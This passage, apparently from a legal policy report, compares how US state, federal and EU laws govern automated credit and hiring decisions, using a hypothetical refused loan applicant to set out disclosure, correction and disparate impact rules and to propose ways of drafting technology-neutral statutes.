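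In employment, Title VII itself provides for disparate impact claims. A Justice Department opinion of 9 June 2026 criticized the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines for review. These are probably the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that employers can still face private suits because the opinion lacks the force of law.

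States can go further than federal law. NCLC finds credit discrimination statutes in every state except Mississippi, though not all of them cover unintended effects. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, names California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York among the states that have written disparate impact into their law. The CFPB's reading of ECOA does not bind state courts interpreting state statutes.

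New Jersey adopted a detailed rule on 15 December 2025 that covers jobs, housing and home lending, among other things. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. According to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026), the association alleges that the rule lets people rely on state or national figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and doesn't require them to show that a gap is large or statistically meaningful. The association also alleges that, in housing and home lending, the lender must prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists.

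The association argues that the rule pushes lenders toward decisions based on race, which federal law and the Constitution forbid. Its objection to outside statistics is strong, because a national income gap is weak evidence of what one lender's policy did. The burden of proof is a closer question. Proving that no better model exists is literally impossible, but only the lender can search for one. A rule could require the lender to show that it made a reasonable search, then leave the applicants to criticize that search.

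### A gap that nobody chose

Suppose A's lender uses the model with the 0.725 ratio for car loans, and A belongs to group 2. The model's thousands of features came from an automated process that kept whatever improved its predictions. A sues under ECOA and obtains the lender's internal records. The records don't mention race, because nobody at the lender discussed it. Under the present Regulation B, the gap is not a violation, however large it is or however easily the lender could reduce it.

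The FTC argues that intentional discrimination claims are enough because judges have long experience detecting false excuses. That is a fair point about a loan officer who picks a convenient criterion to hide a motive, and the Office of Legal Counsel agrees that ECOA covers a neutral criterion if the lender chose it because it tracks a protected characteristic. But an automated process that selects features for accuracy has no hidden motive for a judge to uncover. The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, similarly notes in *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) that most AI systems are not deliberately designed to discriminate.

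The FTC also quotes Justice Thomas, who wrote that a gap may reflect disparities outside an institution rather than its conduct. This is often true of income, but when the web search wrongly reports more bankruptcies for people with common surnames, the lender's own system creates the error. Under the old effects test, checking addresses would have been an easy alternative to identify, since it makes the model more accurate. Regulation B no longer gives the lender a reason to look for it.

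Finding the gap does not necessarily create liability either. Swisher cites *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, a 1979 Supreme Court case on constitutional equal protection, which held that an official discriminates intentionally only by acting because of a harmful effect, not merely in spite of it. If courts read ECOA the same way, a lender that measures the gap and keeps the model because it is profitable has probably not discriminated, although its knowledge would help A argue that it had.

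Some lenders may now see more risk in fixing a gap than in leaving it. The National Fair Housing Alliance's complaint cites comments from the Consumer Bankers Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce as evidence that lenders fear the CFPB would treat voluntary efforts to reduce disparities as disparate treatment. A lender that also makes home loans, or lends in a state with its own effects test, still needs to measure the gap in those loans. If it uses the same model for car loans and roof loans, A's only protection on the car loan may be a correction the lender made for roof loans.

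## How newer laws define the decisions and data they cover

The FCRA protects A only if a supplier of data meets the definition of a consumer reporting agency. Several newer laws in Europe and the US states do not have that condition. Some apply when software affects a listed kind of decision, such as whether to approve a loan. Others apply when a decision depends heavily on an automated score, or when a company uses certain data. Unfair practices law is much older and does not mention software or data.

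| Law | Trigger | Treatment of inputs | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI act (2024) | AI is a substantial factor in a listed decision | Names none | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado act on automated decisions (2026) | Software output materially influences a listed decision | Any personal data; leaves out fraud checks and some summaries | Starts 1 January 2027 |
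| California privacy rules | Software makes a listed decision without human involvement | Any personal information, except most data held by lenders | Companies must comply from 1 January 2027 |
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | A solely automated decision has serious effects | Any personal data; stricter for sensitive data | In force |
| EU AI Act | A company intends an AI system for credit scoring | Names none; inputs must be relevant | Credit scoring duties postponed to 2 December 2027 |
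| Colorado insurance law (2021) | An insurer goes beyond traditional data | Open category with examples | In force |
| New York pricing law (2025) | An algorithm sets a price with personal data | Any data linked to a person or device | In force |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive (2023) | A lender assesses a consumer's creditworthiness | Requires financial information; bars social networks and sensitive data | Applies since 20 November 2026 |
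| Unfair practices law | A practice causes serious, unavoidable harm | Names none | In force |

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about loans, jobs, housing, insurance and similar matters. Companies had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. If they turned someone down, they had to state the principal reasons, how much the AI contributed, and the type and source of the data used.

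The act never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to 30 June 2026, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The attorney general had also said he would not enforce it that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could still delay the new law.

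The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the focus on AI. It covers any technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score, that helps somebody make a decision about an individual. It therefore covers a scorecard that staff wrote by hand as well as a neural network. The law also drops the duty to assess a system's impact, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes.

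The new trigger is that the output "materially influences" the decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring the applicant. Suppose a model recommends refusing an applicant, and a loan officer agrees after ten minutes with the file. The officer might have refused the applicant anyway, and the applicant would find it hard to prove otherwise. The attorney general's draft rules of 6 October 2026 address this problem with a presumption of material influence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants a narrower presumption. In its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues that several of the draft rules go beyond the statute. Some presumption seems necessary, because only the company knows how its staff use the output.

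After an adverse outcome, the company has thirty days to describe the decision and the software's role in it. It must also explain how to request the software's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data. It does not have to give reasons, which the 2024 act would have required. ECOA separately requires lenders to give reasons, but an employer could write "our software ranked your application and a recruiter reviewed the top fifty" without saying why the applicant ranked low.

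*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan. The statute instead requires banks to tell customers how to request personal data under the state's separate privacy act, so how much a bank must hand over depends on that act and on the attorney general's rules.

People can correct factually wrong personal data, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". They can also ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the primary evidence and may not default to the software's output.

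The law does not specify inputs, but two of its exclusions rest on assumptions about them. One excludes software that only summarizes information for a human reviewer, unless the software produces a score, a recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the decision. This assumes that a summary adds nothing to its sources. If a loan officer refuses A a loan after reading the language model's summary, the lender may argue that the model only summarized web pages. A could reply that no page linked the bankruptcy to A, so the model must have inferred the link. This is a good reply, but A would have to see the pages to make it.

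The law also excludes activities related to fraud prevention technology. If the lender feeds A's device and the hour into fraud software that blocks the application, the law may not apply, even though it would cover the same two inputs in a credit score.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, a company usually gets sixty days to fix a violation first, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for the work in the first budget year, assuming it would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw complains that this policy doesn't bind future enforcement, so businesses can't plan around it. If the department does nothing, consumers cannot sue under the law themselves.

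### California's rules on automated decisions

California's rules also start to bind companies on 1 January 2027, but they cover far fewer decisions. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the company decides without "human involvement". A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

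California's privacy agency first proposed a rule much closer to Colorado's law. Its *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human decision. The agency narrowed the definition in spring 2025 after public comment, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different".

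Suppose an employer's software ranks 500 applicants, and a recruiter carefully reviews the top 30 and interviews five. Under Colorado's law, the software materially influenced all 500 decisions. California's rules protect the 470 applicants whom no person considered, but probably not the 25 whom the recruiter reviewed and rejected.

Rejected applicants whom the rules protect can ask how the software processed their data and what output it produced. The answer may include the parameters behind the output, though the company can withhold trade secrets. Federal law gives job applicants no comparable right. Under the rules, companies must also let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human reviewer. Employers don't have to offer the opt-out for a hiring tool they use solely to assess how well applicants would do the job, if the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate.

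The agency removed references to artificial intelligence from its rules. One commenter feared that companies would then describe their algorithms as AI and claim to be exempt. The agency replied that the rules cover any technology that fits the definition. This approach is sensible because a company cannot escape the rules by renaming its software.

The definition of a "significant decision" includes loans, but A would gain almost nothing from that because the privacy statute behind the rules exempts personal information that companies handle under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 federal financial privacy law. That act covers nearly everything a lender collects for a personal loan, including A's device log. It does not cover business credit, so a freelancer who applies for a business loan has a better claim to an explanation than A does.

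### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Companies can still make a decision this way if it is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

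The word "solely" seemed to exclude credit bureaus, because a bureau only calculates the score, and the bank that decides on the loan may have an employee sign the refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023. A bank had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA told OQ the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

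The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court also reasoned that any other reading would leave a gap, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the bureau would not have to explain it.

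Under *SCHUFA*, a company's duties can depend on what its customers do, much as they would have under the CFPB's abandoned proposal to extend the FCRA to suppliers whose data lenders actually used. A disclaimer doesn't help a credit bureau if banks follow its scores. Both approaches share a drawback, because the bureau cannot see how much weight each customer gives a score. A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 people with a low score draws strongly on it, while a bank that refuses 55 may not, and the Court set no threshold.

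The ruling works best when one score largely determines the decision. A's lender combined five inputs, and a bureau score might be one of thousands of features in a model, so the bureau could argue that the lender did not draw strongly on its score. If the lender's system refused A without human involvement, A can rely on Article 22 against the lender instead. The case is harder when a loan officer weighs several outside scores and none is decisive.

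In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she could require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For A, such an explanation could be "the system would have approved this application at 9 p.m.", which is more useful than Regulation B's "time of application".

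The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. California and Colorado let the company initially withhold trade secrets.

### The EU AI Act's category for credit scoring

The AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those for detecting fraud. Because this classification depends on intended use, a lender cannot avoid the resulting duties by adding a human reviewer. But the act covers only AI, so a scorecard whose rules people wrote entirely by hand would normally fall outside it.

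The act does not list permitted or forbidden inputs for credit scoring. A lender that controls the input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the scoring system's purpose. People seriously affected by a decision will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Lenders must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

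These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but EU institutions agreed in May 2026 to postpone them. Those for credit scoring will now apply from 2 December 2027, so no enforcement case can yet show how strictly regulators will read "relevant". Goodwin counts the delay among the pressures that led Colorado to change course.

One part of the act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain kinds of social scoring, including scores based on people's behavior or personality that lead to worse treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. The ban isn't aimed at ordinary credit scoring from repayment records. A lender that marked A down for wedding photographs or the tone of old forum posts would come closer to violating it, but the ban requires an evaluation over a period of time, and a single search may not qualify.

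### Laws that start from the data

A 2021 Colorado law restricts insurers' use of "external consumer data and information sources", which it defines as sources that supplement traditional underwriting or establish lifestyle indicators. Its examples include credit scores, social media habits, locations, purchasing habits, education, occupation and court records. The list is not exhaustive, so the law also covers a source that nobody had thought of in 2021 if it supplements traditional underwriting.

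The law still depends on an assumption about which data is traditional. An input that every insurer has used for twenty years may come to seem traditional unless it is among the law's examples of covered data. Insurers could then argue that the law no longer covers it, just when it affects the most people.

Insurers may use external data, but not in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex, disability or another listed trait. Discrimination is unfair if the data correlates with the trait and its use leads to a disproportionately bad outcome for the group, one worse than the data's relation to the insured risk justifies. The insurance commissioner applies the law through separate rules for each type of insurance. Rules on governance took effect for life insurers in November 2023, and the state extended them to car and health insurers in 2025. The statute has therefore worked mainly through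 regulators and insurers' internal controls. It does not require notice to refused applicants, although Senate Bill 26-189 lets the commissioner adopt rules on notices to consumers.

The New York State Senate's *Section 349-A* (2025) applies when an algorithm sets a price using personal data, meaning any data that could reasonably be linked to a specific consumer or device. The law requires businesses to display this sentence near the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The definition doesn't rely on a list of data types that could go out of date. It excludes trip location data that taxi and ride services use solely to calculate fares.

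Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price* notes that customers of food delivery apps may already have seen the required sentence. Its wording is the same whether the algorithm used a zip code or a year of purchases, and whether it raised or lowered the price. The definition of data can be very broad partly because the duty is so light. A duty to explain or correct all linkable data would be much more burdensome.

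The law took effect on 10 November 2025, after a First Amendment challenge that Mondaq's *New York Requires Disclosure of Personalized Algorithmic Pricing* describes as resolved. The attorney general must send a cease-and-desist letter before a court can impose penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. Legislators have since moved toward bans. In November 2026 New York City's council voted to ban companies from using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same goods, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*. Such laws may face new challenges, and Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, sees a recent federal ruling in New York as a sign of this.

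A lender that charged A a higher rate because of A's phone would not have to display the sentence, so A would not get the notice that a shopper gets when an algorithm prices a sandwich. The law exempts insurers, and also financial institutions to the extent that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers them. Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025) confirms that the law exempts regulated financial firms.

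The EU Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) regulates the data lenders use to assess creditworthiness. It applies through each member state's own legislation from 20 November 2026 and covers most consumer loans up to €100,000. Lenders must use relevant and accurate information on the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. This information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan, and lenders must verify it appropriately. It may not include the GDPR's sensitive categories, such as health, religion or ethnic origin. Lenders also may not use social networks as an external source.

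The directive combines a short list of forbidden data with a general description of permitted data, and the description will probably last longer. A ban on data from social networks raises the question of what a social network is, and whether a news article that quotes a post counts. The ban also applies to the source of a fact rather than the fact itself, so a lender may learn from a payslip that A has a job, but not from A's profile on a professional network. The requirement that data be financially relevant avoids these problems. A payment record clearly meets it, but the hour of an application is clearly hard to justify under it, however well it predicts default.

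That protection also makes it hard for lenders to use data like the German furniture shop's to approve people without a credit score. Lenders can still use bank transactions, which may be better evidence because they show what people earn and spend. No court has yet decided how far "economic circumstances" extends.

Under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, if a lender's assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for a person to explain the assessment, hear the consumer's view and review the decision. The processing does not have to be fully automated, so the directive also protects people whom Article 22 of the GDPR would not cover because a loan officer took part.

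### Unfair practices law

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices without naming any data, technology or type of decision. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. Federal law applies similar standards to consumer finance companies, and states have their own versions.

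The FTC used this standard against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023. Rite Aid had run facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The case involved no employer, lender or landlord, so neither ECOA nor the employment statutes applied. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that a single stored image generated more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores. It also alleged that Rite Aid had failed to test the system's accuracy, check the quality of its images or train its staff. The settlement barred the company from using facial recognition for security for five years.

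The case against Rite Aid did not require a law that listed face images. But the order came more than three years after Rite Aid had stopped using them, and the standard gave the company no specific rule to follow in 2012. A lender that wants to use the hour of an application faces the same uncertainty. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether a refused $5,000 loan is a substantial injury, whether A could reasonably have avoided it by applying in the daytime even though the website never mentioned the hour, and whether better prediction for other borrowers outweighs it.

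The answers under an open standard can also change when the officials change. In March 2022 the CFPB told its examiners to treat discrimination as an unfair practice even outside credit. A federal court in Texas set that policy aside in September 2023, and the FTC has since renounced disparate impact claims of every kind. An open standard can cover inputs that nobody foresaw, but it protects people only as long as someone is willing to apply it.

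### A's refusal under four of these laws

Suppose A lived in Denver in 2027, in Los Angeles or in Vienna, and a system refused A the same loan based on the same five inputs, with no person involved. The four laws below would give A very different rights, in addition to any federal rights in the two American cities.

| | Colorado, 2026 act | California rules | GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
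| Explanation | The software's role | None for this loan | How the system used A's data | The assessment and its logic |
| A's data | Types, categories and sources; the data themselves through the state privacy act | None for this loan | A copy of all A's personal data | The categories taken into account, if a credit database led to the refusal |
| Correcting the hour | Yes | No | Yes | A can raise it in a review |
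| Human review | If commercially reasonable | No | Yes | Yes |
| Excluded inputs | None | None | Mainly sensitive data | Social networks, sensitive data, probably the hour |

In Denver, A mainly gains the right to correct first-party data such as the device log, which the FCRA does not cover. A could show that the lender had recorded the wrong hour and ask for a review. A could also have the stranger's bankruptcy corrected, but not a low rating of A's college. If the lender refused, A could only complain to the attorney general.

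California's rules would not help A with the personal loan because financial data is exempt. If an employer in Los Angeles used only software to reject A, A could ask for the output and an explanation of how the software reached it. A might first learn of the web search this way.

In Vienna, A could demand a copy of the log, the transaction labels and the web summary, because the GDPR does not distinguish between a bureau's data and the lender's own. A could correct the errors and contest the result. If the lender had relied almost entirely on an outside company's score, *SCHUFA* would let A make the same demands of that company. A could also go to court without waiting for a regulator. The GDPR would generally allow the lender to consider the hour, provided it had a lawful basis and told A it was doing so.

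The directive is the only one of the four that would probably have stopped the lender from using the hour. Using the college would be doubtful too, since a degree is some evidence of future income but the institution's ranking is little evidence of A's finances. The lender could still consider a bankruptcy, which is clearly an economic circumstance, but it would have had to verify that the bankrupt person was A.

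## Drafting a rule that does not depend on a list of inputs

Technology-neutral drafting means writing a law about how people use a technology, and with what effects, without naming the technology. The EU adopted this principle for communications networks in 2002, partly so that its laws would not go out of date with each new kind of equipment. The principle is sensible, but a law that follows it can still assume which data a decision uses. The FCRA, for example, names no technology, yet A can't use it to dispute the hour in the lender's log.

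Suppose a state legislator wants to help people in A's position and writes this clause, Draft 1:

> A lender that refuses credit because of an automated score must, on request, give the applicant a copy of every record about them that it obtained from a data supplier, and must correct any record that is wrong.

Draft 1 lists no data, but it assumes that the system produces a score and that any mistake is in a record somebody supplied to the lender. The eight steps below remove those assumptions and can also be used to review a clause somebody else wrote.

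Some writers would prefer no new statute. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, disputes the common view that fast technological change calls for equally fast lawmaking. An article from AEI, a free-market think tank, argues for law that "punishes bad outcomes no matter the means", as the law against killing did before cars existed. That approach works when victims can see the harm and who caused it, but a refusal letter shows A neither. General law is therefore of little use to A until a specific rule makes the lender keep records and give reasons.

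### 1. Name the harm and the decision

The harm determines which duty the rule needs. If a fact is wrong, the consumer needs a right to correct it. If a refusal is unexplained, the lender should have to give reasons. A gap between groups requires an outcome test, and an intrusion into private life requires a ban. Draft 1 deals only with wrong facts, so it doesn't help A if the college's default rate is accurate but has no bearing on whether A repays.

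The drafter can list the decisions the rule covers or describe them in general terms, as the GDPR does by covering decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The Colorado General Assembly chose a list for its 2026 act: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. Listing decisions is safer than listing data, because people have applied for loans, jobs and homes for generations, while lenders find new data every year. Such a list would miss harms such as Rite Aid's false shoplifting alerts, but unfair practices law can still cover those.

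The rule should also mention price. Zweifel-Keegan points out that California's rules cover only the provision or denial of a service, while Colorado's act also covers worse terms that are likely to limit a person's access to the service. If A accepts a loan at 18% instead of 10%, California's approach gives A no rights, even if the lender is not exempt.

### 2. Choose a trigger that holds whatever data are used

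| Trigger | What speaks for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A technology, such as AI | Targets the systems that worry people most | Companies can relabel software; misses a handwritten scorecard |
| A kind of supplier, as in the FCRA | Regulators can supervise a limited number of companies | Misses data the lender gathers itself |
| A kind of data, as in Colorado's insurance law | Draws attention to unfamiliar data | Data stop being unfamiliar |
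| A decision without human involvement, as in California | Covers few decisions, so costs less | A company can add a reviewer |
| A decision that software influenced, as in Colorado's 2026 act | Covers the usual mix of software and staff | Applicants can't easily prove influence |
| Any refusal, as in ECOA's duty to give reasons | Nobody has to prove anything about software | Burdens people who decide by hand |

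Influence is the best trigger for a rule with heavy duties, provided the applicant doesn't have to prove it. According to Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots*, the state asked for comments on two possible standards for material influence. The October draft presumes influence if the output concerned the person, the decision maker reviewed the output, and the decision matched it. A company can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that its staff independently reviewed substantial information.

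Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, objects that this confuses correlation with causation. A loan officer who agrees with an accurate tool for separate reasons still triggers the presumption.

Presuming that a tool influenced a decision gives rights to some people it didn't affect, but requiring applicants to prove influence would be worse. Suppose a tool recommends refusing 100 applicants and the officer refuses all of them, but would have refused 80 without the tool. The presumption gives rights to those 80 as well as to the 20 whom the tool affected. If applicants had to prove influence, the 20 would probably get nothing, because the evidence is in the officer's notes. An unnecessary notice does much less harm than a wrongly refused loan that nobody can challenge.

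A trigger can also assume certain inputs by borrowing a definition from another law. Colorado's act covers technology that processes "personal data" as the state's privacy act defines it, and that definition leaves out publicly available information. The act would still cover A's lender because the lender's system also read bank records. But the seller of a tool that reads only court records and public web pages could argue that the act doesn't apply. A trigger that covers "information about the individual, from any source" avoids this problem.

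### 3. Assign each duty to somebody who can carry it out

A data supplier knows where a fact came from, and a tool vendor knows how its software uses that fact. Only the decision maker knows what happened to A. Draft 1 puts every duty on the lender, so A has one company to contact. But the lender can't explain a vendor's model or find out why an aggregator labeled rent as a transfer.

Under Colorado's act, developers give their customers documentation and the information needed for notices, and the customers notify the people affected. The customer has to describe the software and its data only "to the extent" that the developer has supplied the information. If the developer withholds it, the people affected learn less, even though the customer has broken no rule.

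The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would close one gap by requiring a company that builds its product on another firm's language model to collect that model's documentation and pass it on. A stronger rule would forbid a decision maker to rely on output that it can't explain to the applicant. Lenders would then demand the information they need for that explanation before signing a contract.

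That rule would be hard on a landlord who has three apartments and subscribes to a screening service. California exempts small firms by applying its rules only to businesses with revenue above roughly $28 million, data on 100,000 people or households, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing data. But a tenant turned down by a small landlord still loses the apartment. The screening service is better placed to help, because it can send the landlord a finished notice with each score.

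Tracing data to its origin raises a similar problem. Colorado's October draft would make companies name their sources, including particular brokers, courts and schools, and would presume that companies know where a vendor's information came from. Crenshaw calls this infeasible and suggests that companies disclose categories, or at most the source that supplied them directly. A category such as "public records" wouldn't help A find the stranger's bankruptcy. Naming the direct source would be enough if every supplier had to do the same. The lender would name a screening firm, the firm would name a website, and the website would name a court. A would need to make three requests, which could take 45 days if each company had 15 days to reply.

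### 4. Mark every list as closed or as examples

Short lists of inputs have a good record in lending. *Consumer Credit in The Age of AI* (Langenbucher 2022) describes how lenders until the 1960s based their judgments of creditworthiness on something as vague as "character". Statistics then let them forecast default reasonably well from a few standard variables. A fuller check could find good borrowers with unusual records, but it was slow and expensive, so most lenders chose the short list. Consumer lending grew enormously, and supporters of the method thought it replaced personal prejudice.

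A legal list of permitted or forbidden data makes compliance easier to check. A lender can know whether a product complies before launching it. An inspector can search a model's variables for forbidden ones in an afternoon, while testing outcomes takes months and requires data on race that most lenders don't have. *Tech Neutrality Lets Big Tech Off the Hook*, a Daily Signal opinion article against replacing state AI laws with a neutral federal regime, uses the example of seatbelts ("If you want seatbelts, you must require seatbelts") to argue that general law can't match that clarity.

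The best argument for listing forbidden inputs concerns privacy. Suppose a lender asks applicants for access to their private messages. The messages predict default accurately and equally well for every group, the groups fare equally, and applicants can see and correct everything the lender uses. Consent offers little protection, because refusing means losing the loan. Only a ban would stop the lender, and the ban would have to list private messages as a forbidden input.

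Open definitions have drawbacks too. AEI complains that state laws cover "anything that amounts to computer-aided decision-making", which could include a spreadsheet. Crenshaw notes that Colorado has published no quantitative estimate of what its rules will cost businesses. An open definition also leaves others to decide its scope. A thesis at the European University Institute treats technology-neutral regulation as a delegation of power, and examines who exercises that power and what legal limits bind them. If a statute uses only the phrase "significant decisions", agencies and judges will decide which loans count, possibly years after a lender has built its system.

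Neutral wording can still be precise. In testimony to Canadian legislators reproduced by openparliament.ca, the law professor Ignacio Cofone said that an AI bill could be more specific about bias, and about which systems count as high-impact, while still covering systems that nobody has built yet. A drafter can leave the data open and be exact about the decisions, duties and deadlines. For each list, the text should state its status and the reason for it:

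| List | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Closed, with a way to add more | Companies need to know whether the rule applies, and the list changes slowly |
| Data covered | Examples | New data appear every year |
| Reasons for refusal | Examples | The true reason may be new |
| Protected characteristics | Closed | Deciding which traits to protect is a political choice |
| Forbidden data | Closed | A ban needs a clear boundary |
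| Exempt tools | Described by function | Companies can change a product's name or add features |

Introducing sample reasons with "for example" may not be enough, because the judge in *Higgins* treated the sample reasons as a standard. It would be safer to add that a reason doesn't satisfy the rule merely by appearing on the list. The rule should not list permitted data. Gillis warns that excluding a broad set of inputs can result in fair lending law that "entrenches the status quo".

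Exemptions need the same care. Colorado's act exempts fourteen technologies by name, including calculators, spell-checking, databases, and spreadsheets that require human analysis and don't use machine learning. A vendor that adds an applicant-ranking feature to its database program can argue that the program is still a database. Crenshaw wants a further exemption for tools that apply fixed "if-then" rules, but Fannie Mae's software was applying such a rule when it treated the Zabriskies' code 9 as a foreclosure.

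A better exemption would cover arithmetic that the applicant can repeat. If the notice gives the applicant's monthly debts as $2,000, monthly income as $5,000 and the lender's limit on debts as 36% of income, the applicant can check that 40% is over the limit, and it doesn't matter whether the lender used a spreadsheet. The Zabriskies could not have checked how the program read code 9.

### 5. Require a record of the inputs

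Colorado's act requires companies to keep records for three years, and the examples it gives are version numbers, change logs and notes on fixes. They don't include the data about the person, so a lender might keep all of them and have no copy of the web pages that led it to refuse A.

A rule could require companies to record only the categories of data used. This is inexpensive and limits how much sensitive information they store, but the category "web pages" would not show that the bankrupt person was a stranger. A rule could instead require a record of everything the software received or produced about the applicant, with the source of each item. For an agent, this includes the questions it asked and the answers it got. The fuller record is worth the added expense and privacy risk because A can't contest an item that no longer exists, provided the record has a deletion date.

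### 6. Let people contest inferences as well as facts

A can't contest an inference unless the lender discloses it. Colorado's act doesn't require reasons for a refusal, but the August draft of the rules would. If an inference was among the main reasons, the notice would have to identify it and the data used to make it. In one of the draft's examples, an employer rejects an applicant after inferring socioeconomic status from the person's employment history and location. In another, a landlord doubles a tenant's deposit because of a risk score and has to disclose the score, 82 out of 100.

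The October draft also treats scores, rankings and inferences as personal data that people can ask to see. Crenshaw objects that competitors or fraudsters could use disclosed scores to work out how a model works. One applicant's score reveals very little, although someone who submitted thousands of fake applications could learn more. Lenders still use credit scores, even though the FCRA has long required them to disclose a score that led to a refusal.

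Contesting an inference is harder than seeing it. Colorado's act allows no correction of scores or opinions, and a right to have every disputed prediction deleted would go too far the other way. A workable rule treats the two kinds of inference differently:

- For a prediction, such as a default score, the company corrects the facts and runs the software again.
- For a statement about the person's past or character, such as "introvert" or "bankrupt", the company finds support outside the software or stops using the statement.

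The burden of support has to fall on the company, since an applicant who disputed "introvert" would probably lose under the FCRA's verifiability test.

### 7. Set an outcome test

An outcome test can catch what a review of inputs misses, but the drafter has to decide who runs the test, on which applicants, how large a gap matters, and how much profit or accuracy a company must give up to reduce it. The fairer loan model in the earlier example earned about 2% less than the current one. The lender would have to switch under a statute that required it to give up as much as 3% of its earnings, but not under one that set the limit at 1%. Any number is somewhat arbitrary, but if the statute doesn't set one, a court has to do so after the lender has made its loans.

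Colorado's 2026 act sets no such test. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that critics thought the 2024 act's broader duties would stifle innovation. The state still relies on its existing discrimination law. Under that law, courts divide fault between the developer and the company using the tool.

An outcome test doesn't replace the duties to keep records and hear disputes. If the web search had mistaken only A for a bankrupt stranger, the approval rates of the two groups would hardly have changed.

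### 8. Fix a date and a body for review

Even a carefully neutral law can make assumptions about future systems. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated systems according to their intended use. After general-purpose language models, which have no single intended use, became popular in late 2022, lawmakers had to add separate rules for them. The Commission can now update some thresholds and add high-risk uses without a new act, but the added uses must fall within areas the act already covers.

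A drafter can choose among three kinds of review. An expiry date forces the legislature to reconsider the law, but protection ends if legislators can't agree. An agency with the power to amend can act faster, but it can also reverse itself quickly, as the CFPB did when it withdrew its circular on worker scores within seven months of issuing it. A required report leaves any changes to the legislature.

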